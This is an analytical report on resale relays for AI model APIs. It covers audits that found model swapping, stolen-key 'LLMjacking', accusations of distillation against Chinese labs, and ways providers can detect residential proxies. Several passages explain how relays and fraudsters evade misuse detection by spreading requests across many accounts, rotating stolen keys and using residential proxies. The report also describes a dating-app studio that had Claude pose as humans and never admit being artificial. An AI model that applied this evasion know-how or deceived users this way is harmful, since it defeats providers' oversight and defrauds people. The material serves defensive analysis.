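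Logs from coding tools would be valuable to anyone training a model because they contain long chains of reasoning, details of real software projects, and answers that a person has checked. Several Chinese developers have said that the resale business exists to attract customers and that the profit comes from the logs. Qian concludes that operators could not sell at 5 or 10 per cent of the official price without this income. The service that Okta found weakens her argument, since free credit alone could explain its prices, although a seller of customers' logs would be unlikely to say so.

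She has little direct evidence that logs are sold. Collections of Claude's reasoning outputs circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, but their sources are unclear. Her later claim that relay users' data "demonstrably" reaches other markets goes further than this evidence supports. Customers are at risk either way, because the operator has their text in readable form. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about privacy breaches and illicit data trading by relay services (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

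### Do customers get the model they pay for?

A relay's customer sees only the model's name and the answer, so an operator can send a request for an expensive model to a cheaper one and keep the difference in price. An ordinary user might notice only that difficult tasks go badly.

In the CISPA study, Zhang and colleagues identified 17 relays but tested only three, which they chose for their popularity and range of models, though Qian cites the study as an audit of all 17 that found widespread model swapping. Between September and December 2025, they sent the same questions to the official APIs and to the three relays. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, for 24 combinations of relay and model.

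On a benchmark of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly through the official API and about 37 per cent through the relays. On a legal benchmark, its score was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the relays.

Despite this gap, a fingerprinting tool correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three relays. The tool asks a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. The researchers suggest that the relays used the real model but switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money. Truncated text or wrong settings could also lower the scores, so the gap does not show that the relays swapped the model. The three relays' scores were almost identical, so the relays may have shared a supplier.

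The evidence of swapping is stronger for other models. The fingerprint did not match the advertised model in 11 of the 24 combinations. Six of these matched a much smaller model or a version without reasoning. For example, two relays selling GPT-5 gave answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But four mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so not every mismatch would have saved the operator money.

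The researchers checked the tool on six test services whose real models they knew. It was right 96 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance does not explain 11 mismatches.

The tool may be less reliable at identifying which model was substituted. On a mathematics competition benchmark, the supposed GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5, which is very unlikely for such a small model. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, scored 3.33 per cent on the same benchmark. The relays probably did serve something other than the standard GPT-5, but the tool may have misidentified it.

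*KBF* (2026), a later study, used a different method, comparing the facts that the official model and the relay's model could recall. It found mismatches in 7 of 28 combinations across six platforms, most of them involving expensive models. This rate of 25 per cent is lower than the earlier study's 46 per cent, but the two studies tested different relays at different times, so the drop does not show that relays became more honest.

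These differences can mislead researchers who use relays. Zhang and colleagues report that on one test of whether a model can be tricked into giving harmful answers, the official Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the relays' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher using a relay would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it is. The study found no relationship between a relay's price and its loss of accuracy, although 24 combinations are too few to rule one out.

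### Stolen keys and accounts

A relay operator can also use access that someone else pays for. The security company Sysdig uses the term "LLMjacking" for running AI models on another organisation's account with stolen credentials or through a server left open to the internet. These attacks have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026).

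Demand for stolen access is growing. A Google report covered by SecurityBrief found that average underground prices for AI-related accounts had more than doubled in 2026. Criminals who once stole passwords saved in browsers now also look for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text. Others search for exposed servers. Techzine's report on an organised campaign of such attacks says that attempts begin within hours of a server appearing in internet scan results.

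The gateways that companies use to manage their own AI access are also attractive targets because they hold many keys in one place. Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on several kinds of AI system and found that the exposed material included the companies' keys to AI providers and the internal keys that gateways issue to users.

An attacker can use a stolen key very quickly. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes through a company's hijacked AI access. The attacker also gets the victim's history as a genuine customer, and possibly higher limits than a new account would have.

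Nobody has published a good estimate of how much relay access is stolen. Two reports on the same research by the security company Team Cymru differ on how sellers get their accounts. Markovic (2026), writing for Help Net Security, reports that they exploit promotional offers and possibly steal credentials. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, describes them as dealing in compromised accounts.

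Stolen accounts are also riskier for the buyer. One seller whom Okta contacted recommended a newly created account over a hacked one because hacked accounts were more likely to be shut down. The seller had a history of cheating customers, but the reasoning is sound, since a victim who sees an unexpected bill has good reason to cancel the key.

### How many relay servers are there?

Press reports of Team Cymru's research give two relay counts, which come from different stages of the same search. Markovic reports that Team Cymru first confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the number later grew to more than 80,000. He does not say how much of the increase came from new relays and how much from further searching, so the market did not necessarily grow eightfold.

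Both figures count servers. One operator can run many, and a single server can have hundreds of customers. Some servers may not be run as businesses, because the software is free and Qian notes that some Chinese developers build their own relays to protect their privacy.

The search probably missed other relays. Nearly all of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related programs, while most of the services that Zhang and colleagues identified ran different software. The count is therefore a poor guide to the number of commercial relay services, but it shows that the technology is widespread and hard to remove. The relays were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them.

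Team Cymru examined the traffic of a smaller group. Cimpanu writes that a sample of 100 servers carried traffic mostly from China to Western AI services. Markovic describes a cluster of 304 relays on rented servers in the United States, which received connections from more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong. The average of about 13 addresses per relay suggests small operations, although one address could belong to a reseller or a whole office. Over eight days in late August 2026, these users sent the relays about 14 terabytes of data and received more than 7.

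Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received 1.4 gigabytes back. Team Cymru thinks this volume could indicate large-scale automated querying, but it could not read the traffic and so could not confirm distillation. Ordinary programming would also produce this pattern, because coding tools send long files and receive short replies. Someone distilling a model, which means training another model on its answers, would normally want longer replies.

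### One account, many strangers

Providers count violations by account, so misuse detection works best when each account belongs to one person or company. A relay breaks that link because each account carries requests from many unrelated people, and one person's requests may pass through many accounts.

Suppose one customer of a relay sends 500 harmful requests, and the operator spreads them evenly over 100 accounts. Each account shows only five, mixed with other customers' programming questions and homework. A provider with a high threshold for banning accounts misses the harmful customer, while one with a low threshold bans accounts that carry mostly harmless work, and the harmful customer continues on another account. Warnings don't reach that customer either, because they go to the account holder.

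The provider sees the relay's address instead of the customer's. Only the relay operator knows both who sent each prompt and which account carried it, so only the operator could trace a harmful request back to its author, and the operator has little reason to help. In a 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Chinese AI companies use relays to make their requests harder to trace, as well as to get around regional restrictions and safeguards.

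Comparing accounts can recover some of the lost information. Qian describes how Clio, Anthropic's system for finding patterns across conversations, exposed a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. That worked because the accounts sent similar prompts. She argues that the method would struggle to detect someone who split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and sent them through different accounts. She warns that a terrorist could do this, but gives no example of one who has.

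Some relays make comparison harder by using several suppliers. MITRE notes that they spread traffic across cloud platforms as well as accounts. Companies such as Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their own clouds, so each company may see only some of a relay customer's requests.

The relay's server address can still expose the operator. Markovic reports that Team Cymru found thousands of these servers by scanning and gave their addresses to the affected AI providers. The providers can then look for accounts connecting from those addresses, but this won't work if the operator sends the traffic out through another connection.

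Residential proxies offer one way to do this, and the companies that sell them evidently see relay operators as customers. Markovic reports that one of the two relay programs Team Cymru found lists 26 commercial sponsors on its web page, seven of which sell residential proxies. The sponsorships are evidence of marketing, but the traffic data do not show how many operators buy the service. The 81 gigabytes that went straight to Anthropic were less than 1 per cent of what users sent to the relays in the American cluster. The rest may have gone to other AI companies, or reached Anthropic through another relay or a residential proxy.

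## What has been recorded of proxies in the abuse of AI services?

The clearest published link between residential proxies and the abuse of an AI service is one sentence about Alibaba in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company ran nearly 5,000 fraudulent Claude accounts and hid their access with residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Most other public statements mention only "proxy services", which usually means relay services, and several cases involved rented servers or VPNs instead. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

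### The February disclosure

Anthropic's February 2026 accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax covered 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or about 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic also explained how it identified each company. It used request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, to trace traffic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to match traffic to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It identified MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

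Outsiders can't check these matches because Anthropic described them without publishing the records. It said the companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, but it did not mention home connections.

### The June letter about Alibaba

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee. According to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That was more than the three companies in the February disclosure combined.

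According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* (2026), the requests concentrated on software engineering and on agentic reasoning, in which a model works through a long task in many steps. Anthropic noted that the campaign came after an April memo in which the White House promised to give American AI companies intelligence about foreign distillation.

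Anthropic also used the letter to lobby for clearer antitrust guidance, so that AI companies could share more information about distillation, and for penalties against firms that practise it. The Next Web notes that the company was preparing to go public at the time, and that cheap imitations of its models would be a risk for investors. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the same administration over export controls on its newest models.

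### The government advisory

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Anthropic had already named four of them, and the other two were StepFun and Z.AI (called Zhipu in China). The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

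According to the agencies' summary, the companies reached the models through the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, relay services, and aggregators, which offer many providers' models through one connection and can obscure who the user is. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The summary does not mention home connections, although a relay service or a team sharing subscriptions could use them.

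Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September 2025, so either the dates or the list of models must be wrong. The agencies also say that Moonshot distilled OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but anyone can download that model, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to use it.

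### Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's report followed two days after the advisory. It attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The advisory names all of these except Xiaomi and SenseTime, and also names StepFun.

Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. This period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two totals can't be added together. Even if all 28.8 million of the letter's exchanges fell in May or early June, at least 122 million would remain for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July. That is an average of about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate in the letter. Either the campaign grew a great deal after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic that it had missed, but Anthropic doesn't say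 which.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. Audits of relay services have found cheap models sold under the names of expensive ones, but here the customers received the more expensive model. That makes little commercial sense unless the companies wanted the transcripts or paid very little for access.

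This practice also exposed customers' data. Anthropic reports that the forwarded requests included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from Chengdu, both from users who thought they were using a Chinese model. Xiaomi, by Anthropic's account, answered its users with its own model but later replayed their saved sessions to Claude. In both cases the data reached a third party, Anthropic, which must have examined the material to describe it.

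Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. Qian had been unable to establish who bought such logs when she investigated the relay market. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up its own relay service through a shell company. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers from this that the service's purpose was to collect transcripts.

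### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). OpenAI is the second accuser in the case against Moonshot, but its accusation alone doesn't show how the requests reached OpenAI. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has raised the problem of distillation since early 2025, and that Google published a survey of distillation attempts earlier in 2026. The three companies work together against it through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

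OpenAI and Google have confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Taiwanese yam News article *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). OpenAI said it forbids direct access from China but allows some companies with Chinese owners to use its services from permitted countries. An Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore could therefore be a lawful OpenAI customer and still need a false identity to use Claude, because of Anthropic's ownership rule.

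### How strong is the evidence for residential proxies?

In its sentence about the Alibaba pool, Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 151 million exchanges came through those accounts, which company supplied the home connections, or whether Alibaba rented them itself or got them through a relay operator. It also doesn't explain how the pool of nearly 5,000 relates to the almost 25,000 accounts in the June letter. If the letter's count included the whole pool, at most about a fifth of those accounts used residential proxies.

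Anthropic eventually banned the pool. The home connections may have delayed detection, but Anthropic gives no dates to show by how much. After the ban, Alibaba moved its traffic to other accounts, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This suggests that the replacement accounts belonged to a relay service with several customers.

The same report mentions residential proxies in one other case. A Russian-speaking criminal group used them while automating sign-ups at exchanges and online marketplaces, and kept the verified accounts for later. The group also stole AI companies' API keys, but Anthropic does not say that the group created AI accounts this way. The case is evidence that criminals use home connections to open accounts in bulk on sites with many of the same sign-up checks as an AI provider.

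Elsewhere, Anthropic gives vaguer descriptions or names another kind of connection:

| Case | What Anthropic reports about the connection |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | Residential proxies |
| Alibaba, replacement accounts | Some shared with DeepSeek and Xiaomi; type of address not given |
| Moonshot | A "proxy service network", with most accounts appearing to be in Singapore and Japan |
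| Xiaomi | "Proxy services" |
| Chinese dating-app studio | Chinese resellers, with API traffic leaving through an address in the United States |
| Relay account used for virus research | US infrastructure that hid its users; logins through "proxies" shared with a banned group of accounts |
| Drone software developers in Russia | Rented virtual private servers |
| Military procurement office in Russia | VPNs |
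| State propaganda institutions in Iran | VPNs and foreign phone numbers |

The "proxies" in the virus research case could have been residential, but the word also covers other kinds. Moonshot's accounts could have connected through homes in Singapore and Japan, or through ordinary rented servers there. The case of the Russian drone developers is better evidence that a home connection is often unnecessary. They got past the country check from rented servers, and a provider can't refuse every server address in a permitted country, because much legitimate API traffic comes from software that companies run in datacentres.

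A residential proxy is more useful for hiding the connection between accounts. In two cases involving Chinese police and security offices, Anthropic found the same commercial VPN address and is using it to map the wider network. The relay account in the virus research case was also easier to trace because it logged in from the same addresses as accounts Anthropic had already banned. Rotating residential IP addresses would weaken both clues. Residential proxies would have been little help to the Iranian propagandists, who repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for.

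### Requests per account

Anthropic has published enough figures to estimate how hard some of these companies worked each account. Dividing the number of requests by the number of accounts, and then by the number of days, gives an average per account per day:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
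| Zhipu, one operation in June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | More than 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

These are rough estimates, because most of the published figures are rounded and the averages assume that every account was active throughout. If Anthropic banned accounts during a campaign, each account sent more requests per day while it was active. In Alibaba's 45-day campaign, for example, accounts that lasted only a week on average would have sent about 165 requests a day instead of 26.

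The Zhipu figure covers only requests that passed through one operation for cleaning up reasoning transcripts. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same ten days. If the 273 accounts made all of them, the average would be about 1,100 per account per day, but Anthropic doesn't say they did. The 770,609 requests are probably part of the 3 million, so those figures should not be added either.

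Even at its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent only about 2,100 requests a minute, or one request every 100 seconds from each account. Anthropic's lowest standard allowance for Claude Fable 5.2 is 4,000 requests a minute, so on request numbers alone, a single organisation with a similar allowance could have handled the traffic. The campaign targeted Opus models, which may have different limits, but it clearly had reasons other than request limits for using thousands of accounts.

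The cap on tokens is one possible reason. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, Alibaba would have needed about 2.1 million output tokens a minute, the full allowance of about 21 organisations at 100,000 each. Spending limits matter more. An account that sends 860 requests a day for a month under Anthropic's $500 cap can spend less than 2 cents on each request, which would not buy much reasoning from an expensive model. Subscriptions and stolen keys have different limits, and Anthropic does not report the mix of accounts.

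Spreading requests across thousands of accounts also reduces the effect of each ban and makes each account look more ordinary. A limit of 100 requests a day per account would have cut Alibaba's peak by almost 90 per cent, but would not have affected an account sending requests at Moonshot's average rate. It would also have stopped many honest programmers, whose coding tools may send hundreds of requests in a day. Limits low enough to catch the Moonshot accounts would make the service useless to almost everyone.

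A per-account limit can still make a very large campaign expensive. To send 3 million requests a day at Moonshot's rate, Alibaba would have needed more than half a million accounts, each with its own email address and payment method. Residential proxies can supply enough IP addresses for them, since the larger networks have millions of exit nodes. Getting the accounts and replacing the ones Anthropic bans would be harder.

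### Fraud and propaganda on resold access

Most of the large figures concern distillation, but Anthropic also found ordinary fraud committed through resold access. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps, mainly for people in the United States, and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found Claude playing more than 4,700 characters in conversations with at least 25,000 people. About three in four of the profiles users saw were artificial.

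The studio recruited real people for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls, and paid them for each message and call. Users bought coins to keep chatting. The artificial characters had instructions never to admit they were artificial. They sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or about 170,000 a day. This is more than five times the daily traffic that Anthropic measured in its Moonshot sample, so whether an operation is distilling a model cannot be judged from its size.

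The studio got its access through Chinese resellers and many disposable organisations, which it replaced as needed. No individual conversation revealed the fraud, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of any role-playing or companion app. Anthropic says its general enforcement against fraudulent accounts often catches operations like this one. Anthropic also passed its findings to other AI companies, whose models the studio used for images and for suggesting replies to its human workers.

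Some operators do not need a reseller. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, staying under the limits and avoiding detection. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political organisations, relying entirely on stolen API keys and switching between them so that the requests blended in with the real owners' traffic.

### Biological research through a relay

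An account opened with a randomly generated email address exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within a few days. Anthropic discovered that the account was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to write a grant application for research on dangerous viruses at a state-associated laboratory. Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour.

Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant any harm, and it does not name the people, institutions or countries involved. The research could help protect people from disease, and Anthropic's filters did not block it. Anthropic learned about the laboratory from the text of the application; the account's registration did not reveal a laboratory, a country or even a single user.

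In a separate case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not sell its services. The platform sent its traffic through infrastructure in the United States. Its operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

These cases are a selection of the most worrying ones. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Most of these users disguised themselves to get around a ban on their country, and their research would have been unremarkable from a scientist elsewhere.

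### Denials and doubts

Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, according to The Next Web. Most public replies have come from the Chinese government. In April a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the White House's accusations groundless and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. After the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry said the allegations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

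The ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-owned Global Times, 2026). The reply came ahead of planned talks between the two countries (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The defence of distillation does not answer the specific charges, because Anthropic and the US agencies also call distillation legitimate in itself. They object to false identities, stolen cards and breaches of contract, which the ministry's blanket denial does not address in detail.

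Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told the Global Times in June that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and that Chinese companies had advanced lawfully. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes him alongside Elon Musk, who had accused Anthropic of stealing training data on a massive scale. Neither is a neutral critic, since Anthropic accused SenseTime in September and Musk runs a rival AI company whose model, Grok, is on the US agencies' list of targets. Anthropic did agree to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of their books, which weakens its standing to complain but has no bearing on who ran the accounts.

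Fortune (2026) described the February accusations as part of a longer argument over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that Anthropic uses the label "distillation attack" for three separate matters: breaking the terms of an API contract, creating fake accounts, and secretly forwarding customers' requests. In the commentator's view, Anthropic does this to persuade American lawmakers to outlaw training on another model's outputs, which might otherwise remain a matter of commercial dispute.

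The distinction is useful because the evidence for each differs. Anthropic can see the payments and registrations, so it is well placed to know that accounts were fraudulent. It can see less of what a company did with the answers afterwards, although the campaigns' prompts and saved code sometimes reveal it. The commentator criticises the Chinese companies' founders for failing to see how a contract dispute could become a matter of national security.

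Other critics question the attributions themselves. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that US officials accused Moonshot in July of building its Kimi K3 model on stolen American technology, and that researchers replied there was no evidence for this. Some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The September advisory then stated that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, without giving the evidence.

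Anthropic's report, published two days later, does not support that particular claim. Anthropic wrote that the requests Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and that only one of the misuse cases in the report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may know of other traffic, perhaps through a cloud platform or a relay that Anthropic had not linked to Moonshot. The report does support the broader accusation that Moonshot collected Claude's outputs for training.

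The agencies also go further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. Counts of exchanges are not enough to determine this, because a company may use many of the answers to test its own model and discard the rest.

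## Can a provider recognise traffic from a residential proxy?

A provider can recognise much residential proxy traffic, but rarely with enough certainty to refuse a customer on that evidence alone. Some methods classify the IP address, so everyone who connects from it is treated the same way. Others classify each connection separately, so they can flag proxied traffic without flagging the household's own visits. Researchers have reported very good results with per-connection methods, although mostly on traffic they generated themselves.

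### IP reputation lists

IP reputation services score addresses using reports of spam, scanning and other abuse. The scores work best against an attacker who keeps the same address. A residential proxy customer may hold an address for five minutes, and the traffic from that address before and after may be a family's ordinary browsing.

In *Resident Evil* (2019), Mi, Feng and colleagues studied more than 6 million addresses they had collected from five services in 2017. Most were not on known blocklists, according to a summary by Clark and colleagues.

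GreyNoise, a security company, runs sensors that record unsolicited internet traffic. Its *The Invisible Army* (2026) analyses 4 billion sessions from the 90 days to 27 February 2026. It reports that 78 per cent of residential addresses appeared only once or twice, and concludes that they disappear before any reputation service can list them. That figure is a share of addresses, so a list of the few busiest ones could still catch a larger share of the sessions. GreyNoise based its conclusion on how briefly it saw each address, and does not report checking the addresses against named lists.

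The published totals raise a bigger doubt. According to the press release for the report (GreyNoise, 2026), the sessions came from 5.72 million addresses, and residential connections made up 39 per cent of the addresses and 22 per cent of the sessions. That works out to about 400 sessions per residential address, but GreyNoise reports an average below three. The low counts probably come from a sample of 30,000 sessions that GreyNoise sorted by address type, and an address that appears once in that sample could have connected hundreds of times in the full data. GreyNoise also checked its sorting against scan data from the company Censys, and 38 per cent of the supposedly residential addresses turned out to be servers or scanners. The 78 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much proxied traffic the lists miss.

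Spam provides a more direct test. Huang and colleagues examined the 549,000 spam emails that passed through their exit nodes in 2022. About 104,000 were delivered, from addresses that the receiving mail servers had not blocked. Blocklists at the receiving servers caused 30 per cent of the failures, so they stopped roughly a quarter of all the messages. Some of the other failed messages might also have hit a blocklist if they had got that far.

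A list of infected machines would help a provider recognise only a minority of residential proxy addresses. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* reports 53 million exit addresses seen over 55 days in early 2026. Of these, 15 per cent also showed signs of an active malware infection and 13 per cent showed signs of riskware, which is unwanted software that falls short of malware, so a list of compromised devices would have included at most 28 per cent of the addresses. Bitsight, a security company, presents the overlap as evidence that the proxy trade depends on compromised devices.

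Visitors who pay for better addresses also get better reputation scores. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes test websites that recorded visits from AI agents, programs that browse the web for a user. The researchers looked up each visitor's address with a commercial reputation service. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always arrived from a Cloudflare datacentre network in the European Union, whose addresses the service already flagged. Two other agents arrived from many networks with good scores, which matched the American residential proxies that their makers advertise.

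### Lists built by renting exit nodes

A defender can also buy access to a residential proxy service, send requests through it to its own web server, and list the addresses they arrive from. Researchers call this enumeration. It gives better evidence than abuse reports because the defender knows the address was an exit node at that moment.

Huang and colleagues collected their 2.1 million addresses this way. They also ran exit nodes themselves, and every node they ran for the two services they enumerated appeared in their list. That suggests good coverage, although they ran only a few machines. They could not enumerate a third service, Honeygain, because it rejected them as customers after a strict background check. Services that check their customers carefully are therefore harder to enumerate.

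The main problem is that the lists go out of date. Only 12 per cent of Huang and colleagues' addresses had appeared in any of three earlier academic collections, from 2017, 2019 and 2021. Some households had probably received new addresses since then, and the earlier researchers had studied different services.

Figures for shorter periods come from Snowflake, a network of volunteers who relay traffic for people trying to get around censorship. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) found that a list of volunteers' addresses, once it was no longer updated, covered about 80 per cent of active addresses the next day and about 65 per cent after a week. Commercial networks may change faster. IPHub says in *How to detect residential proxies* that their exit nodes turn over within hours. IPHub sells a continuously updated list, so it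 has a reason to stress this, but it also grades its entries by age and offers the older ones only as a weak signal.

Keeping IP addresses listed for longer catches exit nodes that return, but it also leaves addresses listed after an internet provider has given them to another household.

IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* reports that 46 per cent of the addresses it tracks across more than 110 services appear in several services at once. This overlap should help defenders, who may find at one seller an address they missed at another. IPinfo argues that it instead makes defenders miss more addresses, because an attacker can switch sellers and return through an address that the defender had linked to only one of them. That would be a problem for a system that judged addresses by seller, but a simple list of addresses would still work, because the destination website sees the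 same address whoever sold it.

### Timing comparison

A secure web connection begins in two stages. The transmission control protocol (TCP) sets up the basic connection, then transport layer security (TLS) sets up encryption. When someone connects directly, both stages run between their device and the server. With a residential proxy, the exit node makes its own TCP connection to the server, but the distant customer negotiates the encryption with the server. The exit node only forwards the encrypted messages.

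The server can measure this without any special software on the customer's device. Suppose the exit node is near the server and the customer is on another continent. The times here are illustrative:

1. The server accepts the TCP connection, and the exit node acknowledges this. The round trip takes 30 milliseconds.
2. The server sends its part of the TLS negotiation and waits for the customer's reply.
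3. The exit node forwards the message through the gateway to the customer, whose software replies by the same route. This round trip takes 210 milliseconds.
4. The server subtracts the first time from the second. The difference is 180 milliseconds, which suggests that the person it is talking to is not at the address it can see.

If the same household connected directly, both round trips would take about 30 milliseconds and the difference would be close to zero. A slow connection alone does not cause an alarm, because it slows both stages. A satellite customer whose round trips both take 600 milliseconds would also show a difference of zero.

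Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues tested this in *BADPASS* with 22 rented cloud computers in 11 locations around the world, each acting as both customer and server. For 110 days in early 2022, the machines sent each other requests, some directly and some through Bright Data, Oxylabs, Proxyrack and Smartproxy. The final data set had 92.7 million connections, with less traffic from Bright Data because it cut off the researchers' access after about two weeks.

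The difference was 20 milliseconds or less for 97 per cent of direct connections. For each of the four services, fewer than 1 per cent of connections had a difference that small, and many had differences of hundreds of milliseconds. The researchers flagged any connection with a difference above 50 milliseconds. This threshold wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of direct connections and missed 1.93 per cent of proxied ones.

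They also checked the case where the customer and server were in the same place and the service had many exit nodes nearby. The test missed even fewer proxied connections there, 0.78 per cent, because the traffic still had to go through the gateway and the exit node. A long delay therefore does not show that the customer is abroad, since an American using a residential proxy in America can produce one too. A provider could not use the delay alone to enforce a regional restriction.

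The error rates are probably optimistic. Chiapponi and colleagues chose the 50-millisecond threshold after trying several on the same data. Their direct connections ran between cloud computers, which have steadier networks than a phone on a train or a laptop far from its router. Network delay can affect the two stages differently, which could push a poor direct connection over the threshold. The researchers planned to test the method next on websites with real visitors.

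The test does not flag people who use an ordinary VPN or share an address through carrier-grade NAT, because neither normally splits the TCP connection. It also checks each connection separately, so if a household's television serves as an exit node, the server can flag a proxy customer's request and still accept the family's own requests from the same address.

The test can't detect a relay service that connects from its own server. The provider's encrypted session ends at that server, so both round trips take the same time, wherever the relay's users are. The test could flag the connection only if the relay operator added a residential proxy.

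### Traffic classifiers

A traffic classifier is a program trained on examples to tell proxied connections from direct ones. It uses the size, direction and timing of packets, the small units in which data travels, so it does not need to read encrypted content. It can use the delay that the timing comparison relies on, along with other clues.

Huang and colleagues recorded 3 terabytes of traffic at their exit nodes and sampled 6,000 proxied connections from three services and 11,000 others. They trained classifiers on four-fifths of the sample and tested them on the rest. The most sensitive classifier needed only the first five packets of a connection. It detected 93.04 per cent of the proxied connections (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.96 per cent of the others. Of the connections it flagged, 92.87 per cent were proxied (its precision).

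A simpler classifier that used more packets had a recall of 88.80 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.91 per cent. It also processed about three times as many connections a second. A provider that screens every visitor might prefer it because it produces about half as many false positives.

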